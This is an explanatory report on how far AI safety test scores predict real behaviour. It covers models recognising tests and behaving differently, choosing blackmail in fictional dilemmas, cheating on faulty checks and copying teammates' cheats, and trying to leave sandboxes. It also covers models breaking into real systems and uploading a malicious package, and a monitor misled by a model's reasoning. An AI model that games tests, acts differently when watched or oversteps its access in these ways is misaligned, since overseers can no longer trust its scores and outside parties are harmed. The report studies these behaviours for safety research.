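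### Recognition grows without safety training

Apollo Research reported that written recognition rose far more, from 2.0% to 20.6% of runs, during training at OpenAI meant only to improve a model's skills. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) later identified this as part of o3's own training, before any safety training. In tests of its skills, the model never said that its alignment was being tested, so it had not simply begun to say this about everything.

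Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", a wider category that covers any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model from outside the scenario. It became more common in both kinds of test. Yet in the one scenario where they describe the trend in detail, the rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started. More reasoning about graders does not always lead to better behaviour, partly because a model can be wrong about what the grader wants.

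One of their cases shows that a good score can be hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, a version from late in skills training metagamed in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the version of o3 that OpenAI released, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

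The habit is also hard to train away. Hobbhahn said that in the anti-scheming study the researchers had dropped every run with test-aware reasoning before the imitation step, but such reasoning still became more common.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and newer ones recognise tests far more often. The simplest way to measure this evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, made such remarks in 54% of runs by Apollo Research's strictest definition and 80% by the next strictest. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the model's results.

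In early 2026, Apollo Research's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no egregious misalignment, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), but Apollo declined to give an assessment because the model said so often that it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites the episode as a practical consequence of evaluation awareness. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

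A model can recognise a test without writing that it does, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports that this activity showed awareness of being tested in about 29% of test scenarios. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the method used for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each test transcript, and an AI judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

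A single percentage also combines different beliefs. A model may think that someone is testing its honesty or its skill, and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) shows that such beliefs affect behaviour differently. The paper therefore recommends reporting how often each belief occurs instead of trying to reduce the total.

Recognising a test can also distort skill scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model sometimes recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. When recognition improves a model's score, the model looks more capable or safer than it is.

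### What happens when researchers change the awareness

To work out how far to correct a model's score, researchers have to alter whether it recognises tests and see how its behaviour changes, because knowing how often it recognises them is not enough. The 2025 study did this by editing o3's reasoning. Researchers have since also intervened inside models by weakening patterns of activity associated with tests or fake material.

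Anthropic found that weakening some of these patterns in the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it remark on tests less often and misbehave more. The results for Mythos Preview were more mixed. It became more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from its operators, but deception and power-seeking hardly changed. Even with its awareness of tests suppressed, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any such intervention.

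This comparison is useful because it puts the newer model at a disadvantage. The older two kept any advantage they got from recognising tests, and Mythos Preview still did better. Its improvement over them therefore seems at least partly real, though the intervention may not have removed all of its awareness of being tested.

A cruder experiment, which anyone can run, is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that contains a planted opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

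Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's wider set of honeypots, compared with 30% for the next best model. But it exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. Its good score may therefore be largely due to honeypots being easy to recognise. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

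The best evidence that awareness can also lower a score comes from OpenAI. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which a model has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

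Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose improved the results substantially, and giving a false purpose made the results substantially worse. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the sentence peralice added said that the test measured behaviour, not just that there was a test.

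If a model's guess about a test's purpose can either raise or lower its score, there is no standard correction for evaluation awareness. A developer can't assume that a model that often recognises tests is more dangerous than its scores indicate, or that an improvement is real because the model rarely mentions tests. The developer has to measure the effect for each model and each kind of test.

### The latest system cards

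Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what the results show. Six days later, OpenAI strengthened that warning, adding that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs when the model reasoned at length.

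Critics doubt the improvement for this reason. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the main evidence, a honeypot in which OpenAI planted an extra answer as bait in the software around some difficult hacking exercises. The post calls the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol unconvincing, and says that faking cannot be ruled out. That is a fair objection to a honeypot, but it applies to almost any good test result.

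cheema credits Anthropic with measuring test awareness and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but says the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no idea of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Taken literally, the scoring rule means that recognising a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, but readers don't know whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and measuring how often it recognises a test cannot show whether the company has succeeded.

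Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes having a new model continue real past conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Test recognition is less likely to explain this result than it is to explain a good score on a honeypot, because the tasks came from ordinary work and were not designed to tempt the model.

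## Training on test-like cases: a better score that did not carry over

A safety score can mislead even if the model never recognises a test. A model trained on situations that closely resemble the test may learn how to behave in those situations and not much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with several less direct kinds on Anthropic's Claude models, then checked some of the results against a separate, broader audit.

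### A test made of fictional dilemmas

The test puts a model in a fictional workplace, gives it a strong goal and offers it an unethical way to achieve that goal. In one scenario, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reads company emails showing that an employee named Kyle is going to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail Kyle, object through proper channels or accept being wiped. In other scenarios, the unethical option is to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes the unethical option.

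Models from many developers sometimes failed this test when Anthropic first published it in 2025. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the 2026 study, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training of that time, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from a huge body of text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One experiment supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name.

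Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base model of one of them (the model before any training as an assistant). Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had both finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have been trained on descriptions of the test.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice to users

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. They then collected about 10,000 runs in which the model did not misbehave and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The improvement was surprisingly small: averaged over the three kinds of scenario, misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%.

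They then changed how the model explained itself in the training examples. While generating the examples, they added an instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed it before training. The model still made the right choice in every example, but it now discussed its values and obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour to 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

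The third approach moved the dilemma from the model to a user. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks Claude for advice. One user, responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity, asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why several teams should decide together, and suggests ways to speed up approvals without giving the software more authority.

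| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, right choice only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the near-copies' best result using one twenty-eighth as much text. (Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but their detailed figures imply about 1%.) The quality of the answers mattered greatly. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants from its models, at hand. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, hardly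 better than with no extra training.

### What the audit showed

The audit is an automated assessment that covers many more kinds of misbehaviour than the test, and nobody trained the models on it. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Two models with nearly the same test score therefore differed on the audit, much as drugs A and B lower NfL to the same level, but only A slows the disease.

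Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. They still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. But a willingness to blackmail people probably reflects a broader problem, and training against the test may remove only the symptom.

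It is less clear why the advice carried over further. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it taught ethical reasoning rather than just correct answers, but the better near-copies also contained ethical reasoning, so that can't fully explain it. The advice covered situations further from the test, which may have forced the model to learn something more general. The advice data also went through a rewriting step that made most of the difference to the test score, and they describe this step only for that data. Better answers, whatever their subject, could therefore explain some of the better audit result. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rewrite the near-copies just as carefully and rerun the audit.

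Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the later 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 also often recognised that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

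According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, so the test can no longer show which of these models is safer.

### Constitution documents and stories

The next experiments used documents even less like the test. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The researchers trained a base model on this material, then on a small set of general chats to make it a usable assistant.

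Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is not directly comparable with the results above, which look better, because the starting points differ. The 65% covers only blackmail, in a model with very little other safety training, while the 22% is an average over three kinds of scenario for a finished product.

About 12,000 of the stories showed a character handling hard conversations well, for example by setting boundaries or keeping calm, and narrated its thoughts. None of the stories was about blackmail or anything like the test. Adding these 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

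The researchers found that models which knew more of the constitution's content also blackmailed less, even though a model might learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. There was still a gap between what the models said Claude believes and what they said they themselves believe, even in Opus 4.5.

Early improvements can also disappear during later training, so the researchers tested whether these would last. They took four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout, both on the test and on a lighter version of the audit.

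The researchers also added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and more varied instructions to the ordinary chat exercises in that reinforcement learning. The model then improved somewhat faster on the test. Variety seems to help even when the added material is irrelevant to the task, perhaps because the model no longer learns that safety applies only in plain chats.

### A second proxy

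The audit is a better guide than the test because it is broader and the developers did not train on it. But it is still a proxy, because it also uses invented situations, and Anthropic designs it and runs it on its own models. Checking the test against the audit is more like checking a fall in NfL against a second blood marker than against patients' function. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out situations in which a recent Claude model would choose to take catastrophic action.

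Agreement between two proxies is reassuring only if they don't fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests could do well on both. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model could recognise tests without saying so.

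An audit also loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between training methods. Kutasov and colleagues recommend trying solutions until one generalises to a test that the training did not cover. That is sensible, but the best result is partly due to luck (regressional Goodhart), so developers would eventually need a fresh audit or evidence from real use.

The disappointing audit result is easier to interpret than the good one. If training improves the test score but not the audit result, something has failed to carry over, even if the audit is imperfect. A good result on both still leaves open how the model behaves in use.

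### How often such training carries over

Training aimed at a test sometimes produces improvements that extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would improve a model's scores on public safety tests. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get around a model's rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again.

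The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not optimised for and in audits with longer conversations. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The agents had to improve scores on several tests of each problem at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes three for privacy. A method that exploits a quirk of one test is unlikely to help on two others built by different people, which may explain why these improvements carried over and those from training on near-copies did not. But the outside checks were also tests and audits, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

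Anthropic's later assessment of its own training is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by the team that studies the internals of Anthropic's models, not the result of one experiment. It deserves some weight because the team helps investigate misbehaviour in current models, including attacks on real computer systems, and the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

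The December assessment is compatible with the May study. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly in older and smaller models, that some kinds of training carry over further than others, and said they had no systematic evidence about how their methods would scale. Neither source gives a rate at which improvements on a test turn into improvements elsewhere, which a developer would need to predict one from the other.

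### Cheating among teammates

A model's score can also fail to carry over when nobody has trained it towards the test, because the model is used alongside other agents. Developers mostly test models alone, but customers increasingly run them as teams of agents that use tools and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents in such teams pick up cheating from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one working session of a model, and about 80% of the sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna.

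Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty automatic check, which correct code always failed. For instance, the check might expect 7 when the correct answer is 8. The instructions told agents not to write code that gave the expected wrong answer just to pass, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the check this way counted as cheating.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared file of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted each piece. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

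That comparison may exaggerate teammates' influence, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too. In other experiments, Vaid avoided this by planting the cheats and varying only how many an agent saw. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, with each figure based on 78 agents.

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
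| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

With no cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated less often than Terra (9% against 17%), so someone choosing between them on that basis would pick GPT-4.1. Once agents could see a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated far more often than Terra (86% against 58%). The first difference could be chance, but the second is too large for that. So the first column predicts neither how often a model will cheat in a team nor which model will cheat least.

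Luna's 44% in the first column is also much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar jump to one sentence in the team instructions. It said that the system accepts code that passes the visible checks, and it did not give permission to cheat. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team file and no such sentence.

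### Permission or method

Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning.

But 68% is still very high, so permission can't explain everything. Agents may also copy the cheat because it shows them a method that works, after correct code has failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Catching a cheat may not be enough if other agents can still read the code.

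Warnings from honest agents helped, but mostly before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw was unlabeled, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted".

The habit of cheating carried over to new work mostly within a single conversation. There, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, even with an empty team file, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

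Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in networks where honest agents gave no warnings. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty check, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they can't show how often cheating would start or spread in real teams.

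Some models resisted completely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes, however, that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That study thus ranked the two companies' models in the opposite order. The difference could come from the models or from the tasks, and nobody has yet run the same models on both sets of tasks.

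## AI safety scores compared with results outside the test

Most of the AI results so far, including those of the anti-scheming study, compare one test with another. To find out whether a safety score predicts harm, researchers must compare it with what happens outside the test. In 2026, a randomised laboratory trial and several real break-ins by Claude models allowed a limited comparison of this kind.

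### Scores that rise with general ability

In 2024 it was unclear whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, measured anything separate from general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They reduced each model's scores to one capability score, using the weighted combination that varies most among models. It captured 71% of the variation.
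3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Two benchmarks that people used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers to 80 questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Their correlations with the amount of computation used in training were nearly identical. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the results of these two alignment benchmarks were much like those of additional capability benchmarks.

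The figures are imprecise because the sample has only 26 models, some from the same family. Even if all 26 were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

A developer could raise such a score just by training a bigger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. More capable models may cause fewer accidents, but they are also more useful to people who want to do harm. A model that explains chemistry more clearly will win more votes in Chatbot Arena, even if it is also willing to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

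A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate, because more capable models may really cause less of some harm. Ren and colleagues object that developers would reduce such harm anyway, so the score reveals little about their safety work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also correlate weakly with capability. The method can show that a safety score is largely redundant, but it compares scores only with other scores and with computation, not with harm.

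### Cheating in the tests

Later work found a more basic problem, that models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises. Developers use exercises like these to judge how much damage a model's hacking skills could do. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

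Earlier audits of similar exercises had found far less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of runs. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the warnings had the opposite effect on four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own software.

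A cheating rate can itself serve as a safety score, but it is hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Meta's HackBench tests how reliably AI models can spot cheating. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes the test, in which models search 169 activity logs from AI research agents for cheats. The logs average 264 commands each, and typically only one of those commands is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding the cheats and penalises false accusations. Only one other model scored above 53.

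Asking the model about its own cheating is no better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In the institute's hacking tests, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 9 to 14% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates are well below Kouremetis's 33%, but the tasks, rules and models differed, so the figures don't contradict each other.

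Efroni's solution is to build known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one, which makes the count of cheating reliable. The loopholes may also make the test easier for models to recognise, as with other honeypots. If so, even an accurate count could be a poor guide to cheating in real work.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, researchers have checked a worrying score against physical work, which is rare. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, raising the concern that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. However, these benchmarks did not require anyone to handle equipment.

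*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks representing work that could be misused. The models ran without the safety filters that developers normally add, and the people judging success did not know which group a participant was in.

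The primary outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. So few people completed the tasks that, by a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models tripled the completion rate.

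Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference on one of the core tasks (69% against 55%, p = 0.059). Its members also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

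Computer-based tests suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered over 17% of questions correctly with AI help, compared with about 5% without it. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with help (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and novices with help often came close to experts or beat them. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so their ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, a prediction based on the computer tasks would have been that laboratory success rates would triple, which is above the upper limit of both laboratory estimates.

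Between the second week and the last, participants with AI models came to think the models were less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The models in this trial are well over a year old, and the result can't be assumed to hold for the much more capable models of late 2026. Users have probably become better at working with them, too. Some newer figures measure something different, which is how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by a security start-up, reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A low figure is good news, but it doesn't measure how much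 the help would benefit a novice who got it.

Even for the models of 2025, the trial does not show whether a higher benchmark score means more help in the laboratory. Participants could switch between models, so the trial produced a single estimate for all of them. Establishing a trial-level association would require several such trials, with the models' benchmark scores differing from one trial to the next. Success in the laboratory is also a proxy for harm, because the participants were students working in a supervised building with no intention of hurting anyone.

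### What Anthropic knew before its models broke into real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. The company had found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs, and it discovered a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by one outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

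Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September, which reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the software kept it running, and it eventually broke into a stranger's machine. An unreleased research model had also entered an outside system.

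In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company had already found milder forms of both in its safety tests. For instance, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But the audits before release did not show how serious these faults could become.

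Test scores can reveal little about how two models differ, as with the two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained. Training for the first version included exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. The second version was trained without these exercises and did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between training runs before, and the model scored about as well as an earlier one, Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it.

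Anthropic now considers that a mistake and thinks leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The score had moved in the right direction, but by too little to act on. We can't know whether the first version would have behaved better, because it was never in the same situation.

### Tests rebuilt from the incidents

The incidents exposed a gap in Anthropic's tests, which had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic has since built one, in which a "severely harmful action" includes planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second new test covers ordinary programming work and records whether the model tries to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to stay in.

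| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does badly on both tests, which fits what it did on the real internet. The other models' results on the two tests have little in common. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but did third worst in the hacking exercise. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated as Ren and colleagues did, is exactly zero. With only eight models, that could hide a moderate association, but it is a poor result for two tests that are both meant to measure recklessness. Anthropic has reservations about using these results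 to rank its models precisely.

The percentages are also hard to translate into risk. An AI auditor runs the hacking exercise and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often a model in ordinary use would face an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model's output had also described something about the situation as fake. That was correct in the test, but the same claim was wrong when Mythos 5 produced it on the real internet.

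### Why a few incidents cannot validate a score

The four incidents don't settle whether models with worse scores are more likely to cause harm outside the test. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, while Opus 4.8 was not involved in any of the incidents, even though it scored worse in the new hacking exercise (39%, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7). The test may rank these two models wrongly, or Opus 4.8 may never have had internet access during a task it couldn't finish.

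To decide, we would need to know how often each model was in that situation and how often it behaved well. The four incidents consist of only seven runs. If a model had been in the situation twice and misbehaved once, its true rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Chance can also make a single case misleading. In its July report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from "three isolated incidents". It did find it encouraging that the research model had realised its target was real and stopped without being told to. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped in only about 5% of replays, so the original stop was probably due to luck rather than good judgement.

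Replays of other moments gave equally unstable results. When Anthropic put Opus 5 in Mythos 5's place just before the harmful steps, Opus 5 refrained from them every time, but it almost never refrained when put in the research model's place.

The match between Mythos 5's poor score and its conduct is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic designed the hacking exercise after the incidents, to reproduce what had gone wrong in them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access. That incident isn't a separate check on the score, because Anthropic built the behaviour from it into the exercise as well. A fair test of the new scores would be whether they predict future incidents.

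Incidents can still count against a score, since one serious break-in shows that a satisfactory audit did not rule out such behaviour. The absence of known incidents is harder to interpret, because incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring.

However, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

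### A public ranking of cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) had the highest rates.

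The tracker has a clear advantage over system cards because one outside organisation gives every model the same tasks. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test can therefore easily distinguish Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but small differences near the top of the ranking may be due to chance.

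Agents also misbehave outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the reports. They also can't be turned into rates without session counts for each model, because a popular model can attract more complaints than an obscure one that cheats more often.

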